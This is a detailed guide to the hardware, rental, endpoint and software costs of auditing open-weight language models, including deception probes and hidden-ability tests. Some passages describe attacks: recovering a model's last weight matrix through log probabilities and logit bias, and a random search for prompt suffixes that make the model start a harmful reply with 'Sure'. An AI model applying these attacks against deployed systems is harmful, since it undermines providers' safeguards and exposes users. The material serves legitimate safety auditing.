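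Apple charges about $37 per gigabyte to upgrade a Mac Studio from 96 to 512 GB of RAM, 3.9 times what it charged in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Apple withdrew the 512 GB option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, and did not offer 512 GB again until the autumn.

Nvidia raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000 twice without an announcement, to $13,250 in June and $16,000 in August (Nasir, 2026, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*). At least one shop still sold it for about $14,000. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries, found that graphics card prices rose 35 percent in the three months before November.

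The price of the RTX 5090 may have peaked. The card cost more than $7,500 in October, and TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) lists one for $6,500. In Germany, the cheapest cards fell to €7,176 on 30 November, 17 to 19 percent below their highest prices of the previous two weeks, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026). Complete computers are also worth checking, since in October Dell sold one with an RTX 5090 for about the price of the card alone.

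### How bandwidth limits speed

A machine with enough memory for a model may still run it too slowly for an audit. To generate one token, the GPU has to read every weight that the token uses. For a single conversation, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so the GPU reads all 17 GB of its compressed weights for every token. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 105 tokens a second. An M5 Ultra can generate 71, and a DGX Spark only 16 to 18, although it has four times the RTX 5090's memory.

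A mixture-of-experts model can generate tokens faster than a dense model of the same size because it reads only some of its weights for each token. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of the 128 experts in each layer. Those experts have 3.6 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, or 1.9 GB. Attention and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary add 1.5 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.1 GB. The GPU reads about 5 GB of the model's 65 GB per token, which limits the Spark to 55 to 60 tokens a second. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4.25 bits needs only 37 GB of memory, but the Spark could generate no more than about eight tokens a second with it. Funk also describes dense models as slow and mixtures of experts as fast on this kind of memory. The RTX 5090 would run gpt-oss-120b much faster, but the model doesn't fit on it.

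Long texts lower the limit on generation speed because the GPU must also read the KV cache for each new token. Batching raises total speed. When a dense model handles 32 conversations at once, the limit on total output is nearly 32 times as high, unless arithmetic becomes the bottleneck first.

A mixture of experts gains less from batching than a dense model because different tokens use different experts. If gpt-oss-120b's router spreads tokens evenly, 32 tokens use 1 − (1 − 4/128)^32, or 64 percent, of the experts in each layer. The GPU reads about 42 GB to produce those 32 tokens, or 1.3 GB per token, compared with 5 GB when it generates one token at a time. Total speed therefore rises about fourfold, not 32-fold. A machine's speed in a single chat is a poor guide to how quickly it can sample thousands of answers for an audit.

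Actual speeds can fall far below the formula's limit. Generating one token with K3 requires reading roughly 137 GB of weights, 26 GB for the selected experts and 111 GB for the rest, which are at 16 bits. Sixteen H200s can read about 77 TB a second in total, which would allow 560 tokens a second. The Hugging Face user who ran K3 on such a system measured 16.8 tokens a second for one request, 3 percent of the limit. Communication between GPUs and the conversion of 4-bit weights, which the formula leaves out, took up much of the time. The formula can rule out a machine that is too slow, but a short test is needed to find the actual speed of a suitable one.

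Arithmetic usually limits replay speed more than memory bandwidth does, so a data-centre GPU's speed advantage over a shared-memory desktop is much larger than the ratio of their bandwidths.

### Rental terms

GPU rental companies offer three main kinds of contract. With on-demand rental, the auditor pays a fixed hourly rate and can stop at any time. Spot or preemptible machines cost less, but the provider may take them back when another customer needs them. Reserved machines are discounted if the auditor commits to renting them for months or years.

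Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* shows how much these rates vary within one company. The table also includes the rates from before 1 October 2026, which Asianet Newsable (2026) reported.

| GPU | Memory | On demand, before October | On demand, since October | Spot, lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | – | $1.80 | $0.79 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.85 | $4.50 | $0.79 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.50 | $5.40 | $0.79 |
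| B200 | 180 GB | $7.15 | $8.50 | $0.99 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $7.85 | $9.50 | $0.99 |

All prices are per GPU per hour, before tax. The spot prices are minimums, and Nebius may change the actual prices as often as every 15 minutes. Spot rental suits work that the auditor can divide into small pieces, such as sampling answers and saving each one immediately. It works poorly for K3, because losing one of its two linked servers stops both, and each restart takes at least 13 minutes.

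The RTX PRO 6000 has more memory than an H100 and costs 60 percent less to rent. It reads its memory about half as fast as the H100 and lacks NVLink, but neither drawback matters much for a model that fits on one card.

Larger models need a node, a single server that usually has eight GPUs joined by NVLink. Some companies rent out only whole nodes. Spheron (2026), a competitor of CoreWeave, lists CoreWeave's H100s at $49.24 an hour for eight, with no option to rent fewer. A model that needs 16 GPUs requires two nodes with a fast network between them. Two servers rented separately won't work, since they may be in different buildings, so the auditor should ask for linked nodes before paying.

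### Rental prices in 2026

The H100 and B200 became more expensive to rent in 2026, although hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages. The research company Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, while the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

Another index, from Ornn Data, shows larger increases for some chips. According to a summary of it by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Asianet Newsable, rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200, 65 percent for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on the same summary, gives increases of 143, 111, 73 and 54 percent for the same four chips, and 9 percent for the old A100.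 Asianet Newsable gives 9 to 143 percent as the amount by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation would predict, so the Russian article may have confused the two measures. Both articles report that the H200's rent rose the most and more than doubled.

Rents rose unevenly. According to the Russian article, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter, then recovered in April and May. H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then climbed again.

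SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while on-demand GPUs of every type sold out. The investor Tunguz (2026) argued in April that contract prices lag spot prices by about 90 days. That pattern is hard to see in these figures, since contract prices rose in the months when the index fell. Tunguz correctly forecast that the B200 would stay above $5 over the summer.

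The price a particular customer gets can differ from a market index. In October, Spheron (2026) listed an H100 at about $3.99 an hour from Runpod and $6.88 from Amazon, and Azure had charged about $12.29 in July. Spheron rents out GPUs itself and has an interest in such comparisons, but the differences are large enough that comparing prices is worth a few minutes. Availability can matter more than price. Thunder Compute (2026), another rental company, describes supplies of the B200 and B300 as extremely limited.

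### Costs beyond the hourly rate

Rental charges begin when the machine starts, so the auditor pays for GPU time while the model downloads. At 1 GB a second, K3's 1.56 TB take 26 minutes to download. Two nodes of H200s cost $86.40 an hour at Nebius, so the download would cost $37 in GPU time. A processor-only machine, which Nebius rents from 6 cents per processor-hour, can download the files to shared storage in advance. Loading the model and preparing the engine still takes 13 minutes and costs $19 at every restart.

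Storage costs much less than GPUs but is easy to forget once the GPU rental ends. Storing K3's files on Nebius costs $116 a month in the shared file system or $21 in standard object storage, which is slower to load from and charges 1.5 cents for each gibibyte taken out. The 875 GB of activations saved from a million DeepSeek-V3 tokens cost another $65 a month.

Idle machines waste the most money. An auditor who leaves 16 H200s running for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning pays $5,184. The GPUs also sit idle during working hours while someone reads an error message. Auditors can avoid much of this waste by writing and testing their code on a small model from the same family, then renting the large machine only for the final run.

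### Public clusters

Public programmes give researchers GPU time for little or no money. In the US, the National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It offers time on federally funded supercomputers and credit with cloud companies. Researchers and teachers at American universities and non-profit organisations can apply, as can some small companies with federal grants. Applicants describe their project and the computing time it needs, and successful projects usually get up to a year of access. Review takes weeks, so an audit of a newly released model may have to begin on rented hardware.

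Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, each combining an Arm processor with a 96 GB GPU of the H100's generation. In 2025, the entry-level route to the machine offered researchers in the UK up to 10,000 GPU-hours over at most three months. Renting an H100 for 10,000 hours would cost $45,000 at Nebius' current rate. GLM-5 at 8 bits would need 12 of Isambard-AI's GPUs, so a 20-hour study would use only 240 GPU-hours. Software built for Intel or AMD processors has to be rebuilt for Arm, which can take up some of the three months.

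EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, shares out time on machines such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The 2025 rules for companies, aimed mainly at start-ups and smaller firms, set three levels:

| Route | GPU-hours | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Up to 5,000 | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 4 working days |
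| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 10 working days |

Academic researchers apply through separate calls with fixed deadlines. The allocated machine affects which tools and models an audit can use. LUMI has AMD GPUs, which some research tools don't support. Leonardo's Nvidia A100s have 64 GB each, so one GPU can't hold Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits with a useful cache.

Universities also run clusters, often at subsidised rates. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, mentions a university that charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, against 1.92 yuan on a commercial platform. An auditor who needs only activations from a well-known model may not need an allocation of computing time, because the research service NDIF offers free shared access to the internals of the models it has loaded.

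### Three audits, priced from start to finish

Suppose an auditor trains a deception probe. The auditor samples 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each, half of them under instructions to deceive, then replays them with their 200-token prompts to collect the activations at each answer's last token. This requires generating 2.5 million tokens and replaying 3.5 million. Training the probe on the activations takes minutes.

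Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits fits on a rented RTX PRO 6000. The card can read the model's 62 GB of weights 29 times a second, so it can generate at most about 925 tokens a second when producing 32 answers at a time. At half that speed, sampling takes an hour and a half. Replay and loading might bring the total to three hours, or about $5. Few studies work the first time, though, and if the auditor keeps the card for 20 hours to write and correct the code, the rental costs $36. A month's storage for the model and results adds about $8.

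The same study on GLM-5 at 8 bits needs eight H200s, which cost $43.20 an hour. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, sampling takes about 40 minutes, and the whole computation takes around three hours, as before. Twenty hours of rental cost $864 and storage costs $56, for a total of $920. If the auditor did 14 of those hours on Gemma 4 first, the total would fall to about $350. The assumed speed affects the total less. At the 147 tokens a second that the Hugging Face user got from K3, sampling would take almost five hours and add about $170.

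Running K3 for a day on 16 H200s costs $2,074. At 147 tokens a second, the probe study's answers would take 4.7 hours to generate, so the whole study could fit into a day if the code already worked. Eight B300s cost $1,824 a day, have circuits for K3's 4-bit format, and need no link between servers. They are the better choice if the auditor can find them and doesn't need a large cache.

| Audit | Hardware | Rate per hour | Hours | GPUs | Storage for a month | Total |
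|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe study, Gemma 4 31B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | $1.80 | 20 | $36 | $8 | $44 |
| Probe study, GLM-5 | 8 H200s | $43.20 | 20 | $864 | $56 | $920 |
| One day with Kimi K3 | 16 H200s | $86.40 | 24 | $2,074 | $116 | $2,190 |
| One day with Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $76.00 | 24 | $1,824 | $116 | $1,940 |

None of these totals includes the auditor's time, which in the first study costs far more than the GPU. The day on H200s would produce at most 12.7 million tokens, so each million would cost at least $163. Hosted endpoints usually cost far less because many customers share the machine, so paying for private GPUs makes sense only if the audit needs more than the model's text output.

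### When buying beats renting

The break-even point in hours is the purchase price divided by the hourly rent. The table uses Nebius' on-demand rates and leaves out electricity. The servers' purchase prices are estimates that IntuitionLabs (2026) collected from pricing guides.

| Purchase | Price | Rent avoided per hour | Hours to break even | In continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 | $1.80 | 8,900 | 12 months |
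| Server with 8 H100s | $250,000–320,000 | $36.00 | 6,900–8,900 | 10–12 months |
| Server with 8 H200s | $320,000–420,000 | $43.20 | 7,400–9,700 | 10–13 months |

Few auditors use a GPU around the clock. At 20 hours a week, the RTX PRO 6000 would take more than eight years to pay for itself. The card also needs a computer and draws up to 600 watts, which costs about 9 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An eight-GPU server draws around 10 kilowatts and needs a machine room with suitable cooling.

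A group that would use a server continuously could also reserve one, which makes buying less attractive. At SemiAnalysis' March rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour on a one-year contract, eight H100s cost $18.80 an hour, and the purchase would take 18 to 23 months to pay off. In China it would take about 40 months for either an H100 or an H200 server. SMM reports a price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rents for up to 85,000 yuan a month, and SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* gives 5.45 million yuan for an H200 server that rents for 130,000 to 140,000 yuan a month.

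These calculations assume the hardware is worth nothing afterwards, but in 2026 it had substantial resale value. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 at its launch price could have sold it for more than they paid. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in the autumn than in January. But someone who buys at today's prices risks a loss, as the sudden fall in German prices shows. If the memory shortage ends, a $16,000 card may lose thousands of dollars in value within months.

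A shared-memory desktop can pay off much sooner for an auditor who spends months talking to one model and reading its activations a few conversations at a time. The $22,299 Mac Studio can hold GLM-5 at 4 bits, which takes about 395 GB, and by the bandwidth formula it could generate up to 56 tokens a second. The same money would rent eight H200s for only 516 hours, enough for about 26 of the 20-hour studies. However, the Mac would take much longer over each study, particularly for replay, and most research software supports Nvidia's chips first.

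Buying a GPU can also be worthwhile when renting is cheaper. An owned GPU is available immediately, even if rental companies have sold out, and nobody has to worry about leaving it idle.

### Confidentiality and licences

With a local machine, prompts and results stay on site. This matters if an audit uses medical records, unpublished vulnerabilities or test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into training data. A rental company controls the machine, so the auditor depends on the company's contract and security. Some data-centre GPUs, including the H100, can encrypt data in use to keep it from the machine's operator, but the provider has to offer this feature. Public clusters may require a published summary of each project and often restrict personal or secret data.

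Rental companies and clusters also have acceptable-use rules. Prompting a model to write malware or training away its safeguards could look like misuse, so the auditor should get written permission first.

A model's licence applies wherever the model runs. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including modification. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses and set conditions for distributing modified copies. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to reveal dangerous abilities should check its licence before sharing the result, even with another research group.

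## What hosted endpoints return and what they withhold

Kimi K3 costs about $2,000 a day to run privately, while hosts sell its output for $15 per million tokens. The lower price doesn't include the model's activations, which stay on the host's machines.

### What four hosts return

Fireworks AI, which hosts many open-weight models, lets customers see the log probabilities of the chosen token and the five most likely tokens at each position by default, according to its *Create Chat Completion*. Together AI and DeepInfra show up to 20 of the most likely tokens. Groq doesn't provide log probabilities and returns an error if a customer requests them, according to its *OpenAI Compatibility*.

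| Host | Date of documentation | Log probabilities of output tokens | Other points for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | October 2026 | Chosen token and, by default, up to 5 of the likeliest | Log probabilities of the prompt, seed, reasoning text, token numbers, up to 128 answers per request |
| Together AI | November–December 2026 | Chosen token and up to 20 of the likeliest | Seed, without a guarantee of identical answers |
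| DeepInfra | Undated | Chosen token and up to 20 of the likeliest | Prompts in which the customer writes the chat markers |
| Groq | Undated | None | One answer per request |

Log probabilities for the prompt are especially useful because they cover rare tokens that a list of the most likely tokens omits. Fireworks can return the prompt with a log probability for each token. To measure how likely a model is to start its reply with "Sure", an auditor can add "Sure" to the end of the prompt as the first word of the reply and read its log probability, however small.

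A seed fixes the random draws that select each token, so the same request should produce the same answer. Together AI's *Parameters* describes this as best-effort and warns that it may fail after an update. It can also fail without an update, because GPUs round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order when other customers' requests share the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny change in their scores can switch which one is selected, and the rest of the answer then differs.

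Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Fireworks returns this text in a separate field. Customers can set the reasoning effort, but the setting works differently for each model. With K3, Fireworks silently treats "medium" as "high", so an audit comparing the two would run the same setting twice. With GLM-5.2, the setting also changes the prompt by adding a line to the model's instructions. By default, Fireworks removes reasoning written before the user's latest message from the conversation for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, but keeps it for Kimi K2.7.

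Default settings can also differ between hosts. OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies' endpoints and leaves out any sampling setting the customer didn't specify, so each host applies its own default. Two hosts may therefore run the same request at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). Auditors should specify every sampling setting and record which host answered.

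### Prices

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. They come from Together AI's *Available models*, as of October 2026, and from Fireworks AI's price list, as of November. The last column is the cost of sampling 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each from 200-token prompts, as in the probe study priced earlier.

| Model | Host | Input | Output | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Both | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1.65 |
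| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Both | $0.30 | $1.20 | $3.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Together | $1.04 | $1.04 | $3.64 |
| GLM-5.3 | Both | $1.40 | $4.40 | $12.40 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Together | $2.00 | $6.00 | $17.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fireworks | $2.00 | $10.00 | $27.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Both | $3.00 | $15.00 | $40.50 |

Reasoning can cost far more than the answers. If K3 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total rises from $40.50 to about $415. That is still far less than the roughly $4,500 it would cost to generate those 27.5 million tokens on 16 rented H200s, which would take 52 hours at the 147 tokens a second that one user measured. Fireworks also halves its prices for jobs that can wait.

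### Why endpoints don't return activations

Many hosts copy the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch to them with few changes to their software. In that format, each answer includes the message, its index in the list of answers, the reason generation stopped and any log probabilities, but there is no field for activations. Hosts can add their own fields, and Fireworks has added one that reveals a little about a model's internals.

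For a mixture-of-experts model, Fireworks AI can return the indices of the experts that the router selected for each token in each layer. An auditor could use them to check whether two prompts activate the same experts, but they don't include the vectors that those experts received or produced. The documented format stores each index in one byte, so DeepSeek-V3, which selects 8 experts in each of 58 layers, needs 464 bytes per token. One byte allows only 256 different values, so K3, which has 896 experts per layer, would need a different format. Fireworks describes the option in a guide for customers who train models, but not in its main list of request fields.

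Batching makes it harder to return activations. Each layer produces one large table with a row for every token in the batch, which can include tokens from different customers. The engine would need to track which rows belong to which request and send each customer only their own. A mistake could expose information about another customer's prompt.

Engines also gain speed by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it at every step. Researchers usually capture activations with hooks, which are ordinarily Python functions attached to points in the model, but these don't run while the GPU replays a recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says that standard vLLM cannot read or change a model's internal states, and that engines can cut costs significantly by disabling features that developers had during research. The paper's plug-in makes copying activations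 part of the recording.

Attention patterns are even harder to return because fused attention never stores them in full. The residual stream between layers normally reaches the GPU's main memory, where other software can copy it.

Activations also take up far more space than text. At 0.87 MB per token, DeepSeek-V3's residual stream would add 437 MB to a 500-token answer. At the rate Nebius charges for taking data out of its object storage, transferring the activations for a million tokens would cost about $12, three times what Together charges to generate a million tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

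Hosts could still return activations despite these obstacles. They could limit customers to one layer, at 14 KB per token, or run a customer's probe and return a single score. Users of NDIF, a research service, can already examine or change every step of the calculation, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The main reason commercial hosts don't offer this is probably that few of their customers would use it.

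### Restrictions on log probabilities

In a guide from December 2023, OpenAI showed customers how to get GPT-4's log probabilities for up to five tokens at each position. A few months later, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that such data could reveal some of a model's secret weights.

The attack targets the model's last matrix, W, which turns the final vector h into a list of token scores, z = Wh. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h has only a few thousand numbers, so the possible score lists lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as h has numbers. An attacker can learn this number, the model's width, by collecting more score lists than h has numbers and counting how many are linearly independent. The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown square matrix that mixes its columns.

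An interface that shows five tokens doesn't directly provide the full list of scores, but many services also have a "logit bias" setting, which adds a chosen number to a token's score. An attacker can add the same large number to the scores of four tokens and a reference token, so that all five rank highest. The differences between their log probabilities then equal the differences between their original scores. Repeating this with four new tokens per request gives the complete list for one prompt in about 25,000 requests, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The paper also describes methods that need fewer requests.

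Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities together.

This reason for restricting log probabilities doesn't apply to a model with public weights, because anyone can read the last matrix from the checkpoint. There is also little reason to worry that rivals will use log probabilities to train an imitation when they can download the original. Fireworks accordingly has fields for both logit bias and log probabilities. Secrecy is still a reason to restrict log probabilities for private fine-tuned models, which hosts often serve with the same software.

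Groq blocks both log probabilities and logit bias, but it describes them as not yet supported and gives no security reason. An auditor who needs log probabilities from an open-weight model can usually switch to another host.

### Audits that suit an endpoint

Behavioural tests are the most obvious use of hosted endpoints. An auditor can sample thousands of answers in parallel, change one detail of the prompt and sample again, without renting a GPU or leaving one idle. Endpoints are also often the only affordable way to test the largest models. At 4.25 bits each, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would need about 1,275 GB of memory, more than eight H200s have in total. Together would generate the 5,000 answers for $17.

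Some endpoints also allow the black-box methods that did well in experiments with hidden behaviours, including text completion, which did best of these in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison. DeepInfra has an endpoint where the customer writes the entire prompt, including any chat-template markers. Fireworks accepts prompts as lists of token numbers, which bypass its own template. With either host, an auditor can prefill the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or leave out the markers. In ordinary chat requests, Fireworks treats markers in a user's message as plain text where it can, so that customers' users can't fake them.

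An auditor who can get log probabilities for the prompt can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, as in a test for bias. They can also search for prompts that trigger a harmful reply, even without gradients. The auditor adds a short string to the prompt, tries random replacements for its tokens, and keeps the version that gives "Sure" the highest probability as the start of the reply. Testing 512 versions in each of 500 rounds, at 200 tokens each, would take 51 million input tokens and cost about $72 with GLM-5.3. Random replacements succeed less often than those chosen using gradients, but the auditor can find better candidates using gradients from a smaller local model.

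Comparing two models' predictions is less exact with an endpoint because the Kullback–Leibler divergence requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and endpoints list only some tokens. The auditor can keep the tokens that both endpoints list and combine the remaining probability into one extra token. The result is never higher than the true divergence, so a high value shows that the models' predictions differ. Differences among unlikely tokens may not show up in the result.

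Repeating a study later can be difficult because hosts retire models. According to Doubleword's *Models & Pricing*, the company retired a group of older models by 30 October 2026. It recommends DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a replacement for gpt-oss-120b, and GLM-5.3 for Kimi K2.6. These replacements suit customers who need any capable model, but not an auditor who wants to repeat a test on the same one. If the retired model has open weights, the auditor can still look for another host or run it privately.

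All of these audits assume that the endpoint runs the model it names, at a precision that doesn't change its behaviour.

### Replaying remote answers through a local copy

An auditor who can download the weights may not need an endpoint to return activations. The auditor can generate text remotely, then run that text through a local copy of the model to recover the activations.

Replaying a finished text through the model takes only one forward pass because the model can process all the tokens together. Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change its activations in any layer. In exact arithmetic, replay therefore produces the same activations as the original generation. The same pass gives log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and a backward pass can compute gradients.

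The local machine still needs a complete copy of the weights, but it can be much smaller than one that generates text at a useful speed. Software could load one layer at a time, run a large batch of texts through it, then load the next. A K3 layer takes about 17 GB, so it fits on a 32 GB card. Reading the whole 1.56 TB model from a drive at 10 GB a second takes 156 seconds. If each pass handled 100,000 tokens, the 3.5 million tokens of the probe study would need 35 passes, or about an hour and a half of reading from the drive, plus computation time.

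Two studies from 2026 replayed text that the researchers had generated in vLLM. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) tested whether a model's activations can be used to detect errors in its code. Four open-weight models each wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 programming problems and also answered a second set. Klassert then replayed every answer in Transformers, a Hugging Face library that can return the activations of every layer. Answers were limited to 4,000 tokens, partly to keep the replay within memory. The best probes scored 0.90 at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

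Klassert also compared the token probabilities from the two programs and found "small but significant" differences. The thesis lists replay as a limitation that may have affected the probes. Klassert trained and tested the probes on replayed activations, so the 0.90 shows that useful information survives replay, but not how well the probes would work on activations captured during generation.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models decide to use a tool before they start to reason. They replayed answers from two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream with hooks. Probes on activations from before the reasoning began predicted the decision with scores above 0.90 on two benchmarks. The researchers argued that replay preserves the activations at each position because each position attends only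 to itself and earlier tokens.

That argument is correct for exact arithmetic, but Klassert's measurements show that real programs deviate from it. In both studies, the researchers could choose and configure the engine. An auditor using a remote host may not know its engine, chips or precision, so the error could be larger. For instance, Together serves Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits, so replaying its answers through a 16-bit copy would add the effect of compression to the other differences.

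If the host returns log probabilities, auditors can measure part of this error by comparing the host's value for each generated token with the value from the local replay. Small differences throughout are reassuring. A large gap from the first token suggests the wrong chat markers or a missing instruction.

In a mixture of experts, small numerical differences can have large effects. Suppose K3's router gives its 16th and 17th choices scores of 0.5010 and 0.5008. A change of 0.0003 in either score is enough to swap them and send the token through a different expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that the selected experts can differ between engines, and even between repeated passes over the same text. Its solution is to record the experts selected during generation and reuse them in training. An auditor could similarly reuse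 the expert numbers that Fireworks returns when replaying the text, although the activations would still differ slightly for other reasons.

Replay also requires the same tokens. A word can often be split into tokens in several ways, so tokenizing the returned text locally may not reproduce the sequence the model generated. Fireworks can return the original token IDs, which avoids this problem.

Hidden text in the prompt causes a similar problem. Hosts add chat markers and sometimes instructions, such as the line that sets GLM-5.2's reasoning effort. If the local copy doesn't receive this text, its activations will come from a different prompt than the one the hosted model received. Fireworks can return the token IDs of the full prompt, which would reveal such additions. If a host returns no prompt tokens, the auditor has to guess what it added.

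An auditor who steers a model during replay can see how the probability of each existing token changes, but not what the model would have written instead, because the text is already fixed. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore had to generate new answers locally for the steering part of their study. They added a steering vector to the activations of the 4-billion-parameter model in 100 cases where it had decided not to use a tool. At the highest steering strength, the model used a tool in 62 of them.

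For the same reason, an auditor can't use replay to test a probe meant to stop a model mid-answer. By the time the replay begins, the model has finished writing and may already have sent an email or run a program.

### Dedicated endpoints and training services

Together AI recommends dedicated endpoints to customers who need direct control over reserved hardware. Fireworks charges $8 an hour for each H200 in a dedicated deployment, compared with $5.40 for an ordinary rental at Nebius, but doesn't charge for start-up time. By default, a deployment shuts down after an hour without use, which limits the bill if an auditor forgets to turn it off. The limit of five alternative tokens is set for each deployment, so customers with a dedicated deployment may be able to raise it.

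Dedicated endpoints usually return only text, but some services let the customer supply the program that handles requests. Hugging Face's dedicated endpoints, for example, accept a custom Python handler, which can load the model in Transformers, attach hooks and return activations with the text. This gives the auditor much the same access as a rented GPU and saves some administration, but the auditor has to write and test the handler.

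Auditors who can upload their own weights may be able to steer a model even if they can't run their own code. Adding a steering vector to a layer's output has the same effect as adding a bias (a constant term) to the layer's last calculation, so auditors can save the vector in the checkpoint as that bias. This works only if the inference engine supports a bias at that point, and many models are designed without one.

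Training services let customers change a model's weights without managing GPUs. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, runs forward and backward passes on the customer's data and updates a low-rank adapter. Customers write their own training loop, get back losses and log probabilities, and can sample from the tuned model or download the adapter. At launch, none of Tinker's main functions returned activations.

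Fireworks sells a similar service by the token. For K3, it charges $10.87 per million tokens to read prompts, $27.11 to generate text and $32.55 to train. Suppose an auditor suspects that K3 is hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the model on example solutions is one of the better ways to restore it. Training K3 three times on 100 solutions of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $20. Sampling 1,000 answers of the same length to new problems, with 500-token prompts, would add about $60. The whole test would cost less than renting 16 H200s for an hour.

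A training service can also partly replace a probe. The auditor could train the model to read a finished conversation and label the assistant's last statement as honest or deceptive, then test it on new examples. The trained model can draw on all its layers, so it may classify better than a linear probe. But training may also teach it new ways to recognise deception, so a high score wouldn't show that the original model's activations contained the information, or which layer held it.

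## Software and research services that expose a model's internals

An auditor with a private copy of a model still needs software that can copy or change activations while the model runs. Research libraries make this easy but generate text slowly, while fast inference engines have little built-in support for it. Several tools from 2026 expose model internals in fast engines. Auditors without GPUs can use NDIF, a free research service that runs their experiments on models it hosts.

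### How a hook works

Most developers write language models in PyTorch, a Python library in which models are made of nested modules. A language model contains layers, each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module, and those contain the individual matrix multiplications. Every module takes an input and returns an output.

A hook is a function that the auditor attaches to a module. Each time the module runs, PyTorch calls the hook and gives it the module's input and output. The hook can save a copy of the output or return a changed version for the rest of the model to use. A pre-hook runs just before the module and can change its input. Other hooks run during the backward pass and receive gradients.

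*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A pre-hook in the middle of layer 16's feed-forward network sets three activations to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, giving a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The program needs a function that makes the change, plus separate lines to attach it as a hook, run the model and remove the hook. If the auditor forgets to remove the hook, it will keep setting the three activations to 10 in every later test.

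A hook receives only a module's inputs and outputs. It cannot reach a value that the code inside the module computes, uses and discards. Attention patterns under fused attention are the most important example.

### Research libraries

The most direct method is to load the model in Hugging Face's Transformers library and attach hooks by hand. But developers name their modules differently. GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h" and Llama's are under "model.layers", so a program written for one model may fail on another.

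TransformerLens solves this by replacing the developer's code with its own standard version of the model, which has named hook points in the same places for every architecture. Someone has to write that version for each new architecture, and the library has to convert the weights. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, loading Llama 3.1 8B took 21 seconds with TransformerLens and 5 to 6 seconds with each of three other libraries.

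The same researchers also developed nnsight. The auditor writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of code called a trace, and nnsight carries them out at the right points in the model. The "truth" experiment takes three lines with nnsight and six with PyTorch hooks. nnsight works with any PyTorch model but keeps each developer's module names. *nnterp* (2025) describes an add-on that provides common names for 21 families of models and tests whether those names point to the right modules. The tests catch common mistakes but don't guarantee correctness.

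For short experiments, the choice of library has little effect on speed. Patching a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with each of the four libraries that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared.

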